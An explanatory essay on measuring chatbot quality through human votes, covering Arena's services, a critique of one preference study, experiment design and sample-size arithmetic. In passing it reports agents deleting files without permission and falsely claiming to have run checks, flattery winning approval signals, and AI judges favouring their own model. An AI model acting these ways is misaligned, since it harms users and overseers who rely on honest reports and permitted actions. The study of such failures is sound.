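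These tests are now part of a large business. In September 2025, Arena opened a paid service called AI Evaluations, which gives AI developers and other companies detailed results from its users. By June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, up from $30 million in December (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

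Arena's customers pay by volume, so Sacra, an investment research company, ties Arena's growth to how actively the labs test and release models. A strict limit on private versions would therefore cost Arena money. This gives Arena a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that customers can buy a better rank. Arena would also lose business if people stopped trusting its rankings. Outsiders can use the ranking code and the fraction of votes that Arena publishes to check some of its work, but not the private tests.

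Testing many versions is also becoming faster. Since July 2026 Arena has used AutoEval, a model trained on millions of past votes, to predict how people would vote on a new system. Arena's *AutoEval scores* reports that a ranking takes less than an hour and that its correlation with later human rankings exceeds 0.98. Arena suggests using it to shortlist models from a large pool before the live test. Such a shortlist would favour whatever past voters liked, which may include long answers or confident mistakes.

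### Arena's measures beyond preference

In July 2026 Arena added a factuality ranking, which partly addresses Surge AI's complaint that voters reward false answers. Software splits each answer into separate claims, and AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. By default these results count for 25% of the combined score and votes for the rest, but readers see this ranking only if they switch it on.

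Arena checked more than 2 million claims this way. In the text arena, 87% of claims were true, and answers contained an average of five claims. If errors were spread at random, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵). The actual share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Models that did well with voters were only slightly more factual, and most top models lost points as the weight on factuality rose.

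A developer could try to win on factuality by making a model's answers vague. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one. Arena relies on voters to penalize vague answers, which is a good reason to keep votes in the score.

Arena's leaderboard for agents relies on signals from people's work instead of votes. It began with five signals, including how quickly a model recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist. Flattery can't improve either of those. But two others, whether users pressed the approve button and whether they praised the work more than they complained, resemble the thumbs-up data that contributed to OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o. Arena revised the signals on 18 November 2026.

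In October 2026 Arena also introduced an Alignment Index, based on 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. It counts failures such as deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have done checks. A user who believes such a claim may well press "approve", so the index can include failures that the approval signal would count in a model's favor.

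## What does one published study show when its design is checked?

*AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex* (Esposito, 2025) reports a blind comparison in which people preferred Otus Web, an AI search assistant, to four better-known rivals. Carlo Esposito founded Eyed Softwares, the company that makes Otus Web, so he had an interest in the result, as Microsoft did when it compared Bing with Google, but the result could still be right.

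The competing chatbots were ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Claude Sonnet 4, Perplexity and Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, all in their June 2025 versions. Participants saw the five answers without the chatbots' names and said which one they preferred, and which they would read completely, share or return to. The paper also reports scores for the answers on trust and on cognitive load, the mental effort of reading them.

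| Question | Otus Web | Other four together | Each system's share if all were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | 47% | At most 53% | 20% |
| Which would you read completely? | 68% | 32% | 20% |
| Which would you share? | 63% | 37% | 20% |

Esposito concludes from these figures and the trust scores that users "overwhelmingly prefer concise, source-attributed responses". He argues that AI companies are wrong to build systems that write long, elaborate answers.

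### What does 68% mean?

Participants almost certainly had to pick one answer for each question, because the five systems' figures for reading add up to exactly 100%, and so do their figures for sharing. If people could have named every answer they would finish, the reading figures could have added up to anything from 0% to 500%. The Otus figure for reading is therefore almost certainly the proportion of people who picked its answer over the other four, not the proportion who would finish it.

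A forced choice is weak evidence of how many people would finish the answers they didn't choose. The Otus answer has 113 words and ChatGPT's has 466. If a tenth of the remaining readers give up every 100 words, 89% finish the Otus answer and 61% finish ChatGPT's. Yet ChatGPT can't have scored more than 32% in this study, because Otus's four rivals scored 32% combined.

The three questions also gave different results. If the same people answered all three, at least 21% of participants chose the Otus answer as the one they would read completely but preferred another, and at least 16% would have shared it but preferred another. They may have found the Otus answer quick to read but a different one more useful. "Preferred by 47%" is the fairest headline because that question comes closest to asking which answer is best.

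How strong a lead is 47% of a five-way choice? In the extended Bradley–Terry model, give the average rival a strength of 1 and call Otus's strength s:

s / (s + 4) = 0.47, so s = 4 × 0.47 / 0.53 = 3.5

Otus would then beat an average rival in 3.5 / 4.5, or 78%, of direct comparisons. The same sum for reading gives 89%.

But similar rivals can split the vote. If 53% of participants wanted more detail than Otus gave and divided evenly among the other four, each rival would get about 13%, but any of them would beat Otus 53 to 47 in a direct comparison. The published percentages are consistent with both explanations. Full rankings from each participant, or separate pairwise comparisons, would show which is right.

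### One question or many?

Esposito's methods section describes a varied set of queries, but the only answers in the paper are to "What is ArXiv?". The limitations section says that the study "focused on definitional queries", and the paper reports no results for individual queries.

The word and source counts seem to describe single answers rather than averages, because they are whole numbers and the four sources listed for Otus match the four citations in its printed answer. Participants may still have judged other answers that the paper leaves out, in which case readers can't tell what those answers were like or whether Otus won on them too.

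The number of participants is also uncertain. The paper gives it as "10.000 (est.)", with a full stop where English uses a comma. The exact number would barely affect the margin of error, which is about one percentage point for 10,000 people and 1.4 for 5,000. But researchers who store each person's choices can count the participants, so an estimate raises doubts about whether such a record exists, how many people dropped out and whether some took part twice.

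Generalizing from a single question to others is a mistake, even with 10,000 participants. Psychologists call this the fixed-effect fallacy, and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces it to a thought experiment about nouns and verbs. Two researchers each pick their own sample of words, test people on them and get statistically significant results in opposite directions. Each result holds for the words that researcher picked, but neither shows how nouns in general compare with verbs.

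The size of the problem depends on how much a system's share of the vote varies from one question to the next. Suppose Otus's share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across questions, and each person judges one question. With n people, q randomly chosen questions and a share p, the standard error is:

√( p(1 − p)/n + 0.15²/q )

The first part shrinks as more people vote, and the second shrinks only as the researcher adds questions.

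| People | Questions | Margin of error on a 47% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | ±29 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | ±9 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | ±3 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | ±4 points |

The 15 points are a guess, but any sizeable variation leads to the same conclusion. We would learn far more about Otus from a thousand people and a hundred questions than from ten thousand people and one question. The formula also assumes that the questions were chosen at random. If Esposito picked "What is ArXiv?" himself, the margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that it happened to suit his product.

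Chatbots add another source of chance because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that treating one generated answer as typical is a similar error. ChatGPT wrote 466 words about arXiv this time, but it might have written 200 another time, and the vote could have gone differently.

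### Figures that don't add up

Several numbers in the paper conflict with others in it.

| Figure | As printed | What it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Otus Web: sources per 100 words (4 in 113) | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT: sources per 100 words (8 in 466) | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Perplexity: share of six sentences with a citation | 55.6% | 50% or 66.7% |
| A cognitive-load score on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.2 | At least 1 |

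The first two errors make Otus look worse, so they seem to be careless mistakes rather than an attempt to flatter the product. The printed figures give Otus's answer 1.4 times as many sources per word as ChatGPT's, but the correct ratio is about 2.1. Otus's four citations lead to only three websites, but counting websites instead gives 2.7 per 100 words, which doesn't match the printed figure either.

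If the table did average many answers, some of these mismatches could be harmless, because an average of ratios usually differs from the ratio of the averages. Perplexity's 55.6% would also match five sentences out of nine. But no set of scores between 1 and 10 can average 0.2. Esposito may have lost a digit or used a different scale from the one he describes, and either would make the comparison of mental effort hard to use.

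None of these slips changes the 47%. Small mistakes also turn up in more careful work. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), the three groups add up to 305 people, but the paper gives the total as 303. Unlike the study examined here, that paper describes a public file with every question, answer and rating, which readers can use to find the cause of the discrepancy.

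### Was the Otus answer any good?

Esposito lists factual accuracy among the things he analysed but reports no accuracy scores, so the study has no independent measure of quality to compare with the votes.

The printed answers allow a partial check. ArXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, and it does not put them through peer review, in which other experts assess a paper before a journal publishes it. This may be the most useful fact for a student deciding whether to rely on a paper from the site. The Otus answer is the only one of the five that doesn't mention peer review.

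The most popular answer omits peer review, but that alone doesn't make it a bad answer. Someone who saw the word "arXiv" in a news story may only have wanted to know that it is a website for scientific papers. But a marking sheet for completeness would probably include peer review, and the most popular answer would score lower than the other four on that point.

Short answers tend to lose important points along with the padding. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how models answer when they have a cue that the user likes short answers. With the cue, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of critical items the model included fell from 88% to 70%. The share fell from 96% to 89% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 94% to 87% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

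The models cut optional material much more heavily than critical material, so their cuts depended at least partly on importance. Gemini kept 23% of the optional items, down from 45%. Still, a reader who sees only the short version can't tell that a critical item is missing, and so would have no reason to vote against that version.

### Did people trust the sources?

Esposito's main explanation is that brevity and sources made people trust an answer and want to use it. The part about sources is hard to reconcile with his own trust scores, because participants trusted Claude and Leo, which gave no sources, more than ChatGPT, which gave eight, and Perplexity, which gave ten.

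This doesn't show that sources put people off. Perhaps they helped ChatGPT a little while its length hurt it a lot. The trouble is that five answers can't settle the matter, because they differ in length, sources, layout and wording all at once. Suppose an analyst tried to explain the five trust scores with four features:

trust = a + b₁ × length + b₂ × sources + b₃ × reading ease + b₄ × layout

The analysis has five unknown numbers and five answers to estimate them from. Unless some features vary exactly together, the analyst can find values that fit any five scores perfectly, even made-up ones, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that the values are correct. Adding participants would make the five scores more precise, but separating the causes would require more answers.

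The readability scores also don't support the criticism of complexity in the title. Esposito cites Rudolf Flesch's 1948 readability formula, which gives better scores for shorter sentences and words with fewer syllables. ChatGPT's answer was long, but it scored as the easiest of the five to read. Esposito also cites Daniel Oppenheimer's 2006 paper on how needlessly long words can make a writer seem less intelligent. That may well be true, but it can't explain why people chose Otus over an answer with easier language.

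He also sees an "uncanny valley", a term from robotics for the unease people feel when a machine seems almost human. Five answers are too few to show this pattern. A researcher would need many answers, ranging from mechanical to fully natural, with ratings of how human each one sounded.

Esposito argues that people trust systems that admit uncertainty, but a question about what arXiv is gives a chatbot little to be uncertain about. The best evidence is against this claim. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, one whose plan was fixed in advance, with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants who saw the AI's low-confidence passages highlighted in orange trusted the answers less and were less willing to share them. Trust also fell when high-confidence passages were highlighted in green as well. An admission such as "I'm not sure about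 the date" may work differently from coloured highlighting, but Esposito's study doesn't test that either.

### What survives

It is still a reasonable hypothesis that people with a simple question like a short answer with a few sources. Other researchers have tested parts of it with better designs.

There is fairly good evidence that showing sources affects how people judge an answer. Li and Aral took answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics and randomly chose who would see them with references. The references raised people's trust and their willingness to share the answer with a friend interested in the topic. Because the answers were otherwise the same, length and wording can't explain the difference.

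References made a statistically significant difference on three of the nine topics (jobs and AI, police oversight, and inflation) but not on the other six, which included vaccines and gun control. A researcher who tested only one topic could have concluded either that references work or that they don't, depending on which one they chose.

Ding and colleagues let people ask their own questions, which ChatGPT answered in no more than three sentences. The researchers then added zero, one or five citations, which they found by searching Google for pages relevant to the answer. People trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations did not raise trust any further. The statistical test treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, so it overstates the certainty of the result. If the finding is right, a few sources may raise trust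 as much as Perplexity's ten.

Neither experiment shows that the answers people trust more are more trustworthy. In Li and Aral's study, invalid or invented references raised trust as much as real ones. Ding and colleagues found that random citations lowered trust compared with relevant ones, perhaps because the random links came from other people's questions and anyone who hovered over one could see that it was out of place. But participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. Esposito recommends building systems around sources partly so that users can verify what they read, but these participants rarely did.

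The evidence on brevity is weaker. In *Search Arena*, where people compared chatbots that search the web, longer answers tended to win. The length coefficient was 0.334 overall, so a one-unit advantage in length would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 58%. For factual lookups, the type of request closest to "What is ArXiv?", the coefficient was 0.156, which gives 54%. People cared less about length when they wanted a fact, as Esposito's hypothesis predicts, but longer answers were still slightly more likely to win.

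The longer answers may have contained more information. Answers to factual lookups averaged only 168 words, so the result may not apply to a comparison between 113 words and 466. People could well prefer 170 words to 110 but find 466 too many. Even a firm finding about factual lookups would cover only 19.3% of the requests on the site.

Esposito recognises some of these limits, writing that preferences may differ for analysis, creative work and instructions, that he measured preference and not performance, and that people who like a short answer now might learn more from a detailed one. He also sensibly advises developers to keep answers short for simple questions and allow more length for complex ones. His limitations section doesn't mention the estimated sample or the fact that length, sources and layout varied together. In his conclusion he returns to "current trends in AI development"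 as a whole, though a study of definitions isn't enough to judge them.

### What a reader would need

arXiv lists one version of the paper, submitted on 27 July 2025, and nobody seems to have published a reply. The five products have changed since then, so only the original data, not a repeat of the test, could show whether the original result was right.

The most useful release would be a table with one row for each judgment. Each row would contain an anonymized participant ID, the question, the order of the five answers, and the replies about preference, reading, sharing and returning. Readers could then count the participants, see whether people could choose more than one answer, calculate Otus's share for each question, and check whether the answer in the first position won more often.

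Readers would also need the full text of every answer, the date, the settings and the rule Esposito used to choose the questions. Someone who knows the subject could then mark the answers for accuracy without seeing the votes. The exact wording given to participants matters too, because the percentages mean different things if the question was "which would you read completely?" or "would you read this completely?"

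Releasing this much data is practical. The *Search Arena* team published 24,069 conversations with the models' names, the votes and the web addresses each model had retrieved. The data for a single question and five answers would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.

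## How can a study measure preference and quality separately?

Suppose a company wants to claim that renters in England prefer its chatbot, Assistant A, to a rival, Assistant B, and that A gives more accurate advice. Votes from renters can support the claim about preference. To test the claim about accuracy, people who know housing law have to mark the same answers without seeing the votes.

### Building the study

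The researchers begin with a claim that could prove false: "On questions about renting, A wins more than half of the decisive votes against B." They also decide how many votes to collect, how to treat ties and when to discard a vote, and they publish the dated plan.

Next they collect 200 questions from renters who don't know which chatbots are in the study, and close the list before either chatbot answers. They put every question to both chatbots in the same week, through ordinary accounts and with one attempt each. They save the full answers with the model versions, settings and dates. Everyone judges the saved text, so a model update during judging can't change the result. Adding an unchanged model from an earlier study would show whether voters' standards have changed.

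Each voter sees the two answers in random left-right order, without the chatbots' names. Both answers should appear in full and at the same time, because voters on Compar:IA judged identical text differently depending on how it arrived on the screen. The voter then says which answer they would rather have received, or presses "tie" or "both are bad".

Some companies collect scores as well as preferences. In the procedure Cohere describes in *Command A* (2025), annotators score each answer from 1 to 5 and can label common faults before choosing between the two on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". About 65 annotators share 800 comparisons. But the scores don't separate preference from quality, because the same person gives both the scores and the preference, and labelling an answer's faults may change which answer that person chooses.

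In the renting study, two housing advisers therefore mark the answers, with the names removed. Before they start, they write a marking sheet for each question, listing the facts a good answer needs and the mistakes that could cost a renter money. They mark one claim at a time, because giving overall scores would tempt them to take the same shortcuts as voters. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended over three rounds of marking to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. They also merged the separate criteria into a few general impressions and missed some factual errors.

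A marking sheet can also be too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested AI graders that had only a list of accepted answers. Across 624 answers, they wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the list was incomplete. An answer that matches the list is nearly always right, so graders can limit their research to answers that don't match.

Suppose chatbot A wins 56% of the decisive votes, while the advisers find a serious error in 24 of A's 200 answers and 12 of B's. Renters prefer A even though it is less accurate. For the 30 questions on which only one of the two answers had a serious error, the researchers can count how often renters chose the other answer. If they did so 47% of the time, they did no better than chance on those questions. That result doesn't explain why they chose as they did, since the answers also differed in length, tone,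 layout and other ways.

### The same answer in four forms

To find out what voters respond to, researchers have to create the differences between answers themselves. For example, a user might ask, "How long does my landlord have to protect my deposit?" In England, the landlord has 30 days to put the deposit into an approved scheme. The researchers write a correct answer that gives 30 days and a wrong one that is identical except that it gives 90. They then make a copy of each with the deadline in bold and the steps in a list. This produces four answers: correct and plain, correct and formatted, wrong and plain, and wrong and formatted.

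Each voter sees one of the four forms, chosen at random, next to the same answer from another chatbot. Because the other answer never changes, any difference in vote share among the four forms that is larger than chance would explain must come from the deadline or the formatting. The table shows two hypothetical results.

| Share of votes won against the same rival | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|
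| Correct, plain | 55% | 55% |
| Correct, formatted | 61% | 67% |
| Wrong, plain | 45% | 45% |
| Wrong, formatted | 57% | 51% |

The effect of correctness is the gap between the correct and the wrong form. In Result 1 it is 10 points for plain answers (55 − 45) and 4 points for formatted ones (61 − 57), an average of 7. The effect of formatting is 6 points for the correct answer and 12 for the wrong one, an average of 9. The interaction is how much formatting changes the effect of correctness, here 4 − 10, or −6 points.

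| Effect, in percentage points | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, plain answers | +10 | +10 |
| Correctness, formatted answers | +4 | +16 |
| Correctness, average | +7 | +13 |
| Formatting, average | +9 | +9 |
| Interaction | −6 | +6 |

In Result 1, formatting offsets much of the harm a wrong deadline does. The wrong answer with bold text does slightly better than the correct one without it, perhaps because a tidy list looks authoritative and people stop checking. In Result 2, formatting makes correctness matter more. This might happen if voters who knew the rule, or were willing to look it up, noticed the deadline because it was bold.

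Formatting adds nine points on average in both Result 1 and Result 2, so an experiment that varied only the formatting could not distinguish them. If style control subtracted those nine points from a model's score, it would mostly remove a bias in Result 1, but in Result 2 it would partly penalise a layout that helps people choose the right answer.

Researchers have tried parts of this design. Hosking and colleagues varied the style of their texts, but the content changed too. Raghunath and colleagues varied the correctness of the advice but not its formatting.

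A weaker alternative is to match existing texts instead of editing them. For *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), researchers chose pairs of human and AI fact-checks whose average lengths differed by only 5%, then had 99 people compare five pairs each in random order. Length can't explain much of the result, but the paired texts still differed in every other respect. Human and AI articles that happen to be equally long may also be untypical of human and AI articles in general.

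The four-form experiment also has weak points. A wrong deadline is only one kind of mistake, and some mistakes are far easier to notice than others, so the researchers need many questions. The wrong versions should copy errors that chatbots really make. No voter should see two forms of the same answer, because the changed number would reveal what the experiment is testing. At the end, the researchers have to tell every voter the correct deadline, since many will have read the wrong one.

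### How many votes are enough?

Suppose A would win 55% of decisive votes in the long run. A small study could easily miss a lead that size. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If p is the true win rate, the number of votes is about:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

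The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For p = 0.55, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.42)², or about 1.95, and the denominator is 0.0025, so the study needs about 780 decisive votes.

That figure assumes independent votes, such as one from each of 780 people. In practice each person usually casts several, and someone who dislikes lists will vote against them every time. If each person casts m votes and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the researchers should multiply the total by:

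1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person casts ten votes and the correlation between votes by the same person is 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many votes, or about 1,490 instead of 780. That requires 149 people rather than 78.

| A's true win rate | Independent votes | Votes at ten per person | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 370 | 37 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,490 | 149 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 9,300 | 930 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 37,300 | 3,730 |

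The bottom row corresponds to the predicted win rate between the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. All these numbers exclude votes for a tie or "both are bad". On Chatbot Arena, users picked no winner in more than a third of votes. At that rate, a person has to make 15 or 16 comparisons to pick a winner ten times.

Votes on the same question are also correlated, because one answer may be better than the other. If each question gets ten votes with a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier rises from 1.9 to about 2.8 (1 + 0.9 + 0.9), and the study needs roughly 2,200 votes on 220 questions.

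The four-form experiment needs still more votes, particularly to detect the interaction. About 400 independent votes on each form are enough to detect an average correctness effect of 7 points. Detecting an interaction of 6 points takes about 2,200 votes on each form, or 8,700 in all, because the interaction is a difference between two differences, so the chance errors of all four win rates add up.

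*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recommends a pilot study of 30 to 100 decisive votes. To find the number of votes needed for 90% power, researchers then divide 2.63 by the square of the difference between the pilot's win rate and 50%. A pilot win rate of 56% gives 2.63 / 0.06², or about 730 votes. But a pilot of 50 votes has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. It is safer to use the pilot to test the instructions, and to base the sample size on the smallest lead that would matter.

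In 41% of the model comparisons on BigCodeArena, a site for judging computer programs, the stronger model won at most 60% of decisive votes. The paper advises researchers who run out of money before settling such a close contest to say that the study was too small, rather than that the systems are equal.

### When voters can run the code

Voters can test some answers before voting. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where a visitor asks for a program and two unnamed models each write one. The site runs both programs and shows the results only when both have finished, so a faster model gains no advantage. The visitor can then click through the programs, type into them and edit the code. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from about 14,000 conversations over five months, including only those in which the visitor had sent at least two messages and the code had run.

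Two experienced programmers later judged 470 of these comparisons without knowing how the visitors had voted. One agreed with the visitors 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the visitors. Their agreement with the visitors was higher than the 68% in *Search Arena*, although the tasks and the experts were different.

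It isn't clear how much of this agreement came from running the code, because no group voted without running it. Zhuo and colleagues had 15 AI models predict the human votes, first from the conversation alone and then with the programs' output as well. Thirteen did better with the output and two did worse, which hints that running the code contributed to the agreement. Even the best model matched only 66% of the votes.

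The programmers were also giving their own preferences, not marking correctness. Two working programs can handle a typing mistake differently, and experts can reasonably disagree about which is nicer to use. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which people tried out a program's interface, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. In that time a tester can find a button that does nothing, but would miss a calendar error that appears only in leap years. To measure quality as well, researchers could run hidden tests on every program and compare the results with the votes.

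### Did the voters read the answers?

A study can at least discard votes from people who weren't paying attention. In RSI Arena, the small arena for chatbots trained by AI agents, Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. If most votes from one browser failed this check, they discarded every vote from that browser. They also excluded the organisers' own votes. These rules left 1,291 of 1,685 votes in the first round and 1,319 of 1,444 in the second.

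The researchers also slipped in comparisons in which one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of 102 of these tests in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second, which is good evidence that they were looking at the text. The results are only weak evidence that voters could spot a false statement in a relevant answer, which is much harder.

Discarding fast votes can shift the result. People are more likely to rush through a pair of long answers, so the remaining votes may overrepresent pairs of short answers. Researchers can guard against this by setting the cutoff in advance and reporting the result with and without the discarded votes.

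RSI Arena also shows why votes and tests of ability should be reported separately. Huang and colleagues ran 20 benchmarks alongside the voting. After the agents had trained their chatbots further on the voters' feedback, eight of the ten chatbots moved closer to NVIDIA's unchanged reference model in the votes, but gains in votes had no clear link to gains on the benchmarks. The chatbot trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters, but its score for giving useful help with harmful requests, where lower is safer, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. A single combined score could have hidden that increase.

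The same chatbot also lost 18 points on the researchers' summary of its benchmark results, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring software expected. An independent standard can also mismeasure quality, so someone should read a sample of the answers that fail it.

### Good answers that didn't help

Even a correct answer that people like may not lead them to the right decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants imagined having the symptoms in a written scenario, then said which conditions might explain the symptoms and what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted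 website.

The answer key came from doctors who took no other part in the test. Three of them revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| AI models playing the patient, with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
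| People with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the group without one, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. Information was lost at two points. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. Many people who received a correct suggestion then left it out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and people were not very good at identifying the correct ones.

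Small differences in how people described their symptoms could be dangerous. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, one person with the symptoms of a bleed around the brain described "the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly sent them for emergency care. Another described a "terrible headache" and was told to rest in a dark room.

The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Participants also worked from a script, without the fear or pain of a real illness. But a better score on medical knowledge would not be enough to show that the problem has gone, because the chatbots' exam results didn't predict how well people would do with them. Simulated patients didn't predict this either. Their results were only weakly related to those of real people on the level of care, and unrelated on conditions.

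Bean and colleagues published their plan in advance. When technical failures forced them to replace 98 participants and change the rule for when to stop, they reported both changes, along with the analyses they added later. Readers can therefore tell which parts of the study they had planned.

The renting study could use this approach by adding a group who each read only one answer and then act on it. They might say by what date the landlord must protect the deposit and what they would do if that date had passed. The share who answer correctly is a task outcome, and it can differ from both the vote and the advisers' marks because a correct and popular answer can still leave people unsure what to do.

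### When the graders are wrong too

Experts disagree, and a study with only one grader can't show how much. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) is a review of 71 studies. Panels generally had five members or fewer, and researchers often made up their own marking criteria. The review sorted these criteria into six qualities, such as accuracy, safety and completeness, but the studies defined them differently. Readers therefore can't compare accuracy scores from two studies unless both publish their marking sheets.

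Random grading mistakes make two systems look more alike in quality than they are. If graders misjudge one answer in ten, whether it is right or wrong, a true gap of ten percentage points in accuracy shrinks to eight. Mistakes that always go against one system are more serious because they can reverse the ranking. For example, graders using a strict marking sheet may repeatedly fail a chatbot for correct answers that the sheet's designers didn't think of. Grading more answers won't fix that, but a second grader with a different background might notice it.

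Many questions have no answer key. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 317 million judgments that people had made in ordinary life, such as upvoting a joke or accepting a paper. They tried to predict these judgments from things a program can check, then from criteria that people can put into words, and finally with a model trained on the texts. The trained model did better than the written criteria in every field. Even in mathematics, the criteria did not account for 8% to 26% of the preference the model could predict, depending on the task.

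The gap might be taste that people share but can't explain, though the researchers don't claim to have proved this. Either way, a long marking sheet for a poem would probably miss some of what readers value in it. A study can still check whether the poem has the 14 lines the user asked for. For qualities it can't check this way, it should report the vote as a preference and not give the poem a quality score.

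AI judges are cheap enough to mark every answer, but they tend to favour their own model's answers. In the medical comparisons by Ansari and colleagues, this happened with and without a marking rubric, so clearer instructions may not remove the bias. In simulated consultations, judges also ranked their own model's conversation 0.53 to 0.62 positions too high on average. The simplest precaution is to use judges from several companies and exclude any whose maker has a system in the study.

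Researchers should also compare an AI judge with people before relying on it. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test for this and finds that judges that pass with 300 items usually already pass with about 100. But on datasets where people often disagree, the verdict could depend on how many people annotated each item. In six cases, a judge failed with three human annotations per item and passed with ten. All six were close to the pass mark, so the score and the number of annotations per item are more informative than the verdict alone.

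### What to report

- The claim, the date of the plan, any departures from it, and who paid.
- The full list of questions, who chose them, and whether they had seen any answers.
- Every answer in full, with the model version, settings and date.
- Who voted, how they were recruited, how many votes each person cast, and which votes the researchers discarded and why.
- The exact wording of the voting question and the buttons, how the answers appeared on screen, and who knew which system was which.
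- Wins, losses, ties and "both are bad" for each question, with any style-adjusted result next to the unadjusted one.
- A margin of error that allows for repeated votes by the same people and on the same questions.
- Who graded correctness, their marking sheet, how often they agreed, and whether they could see the votes or the names.
- Preference, correctness and task outcomes as separate figures, and how often voters preferred an answer that the graders had marked wrong.
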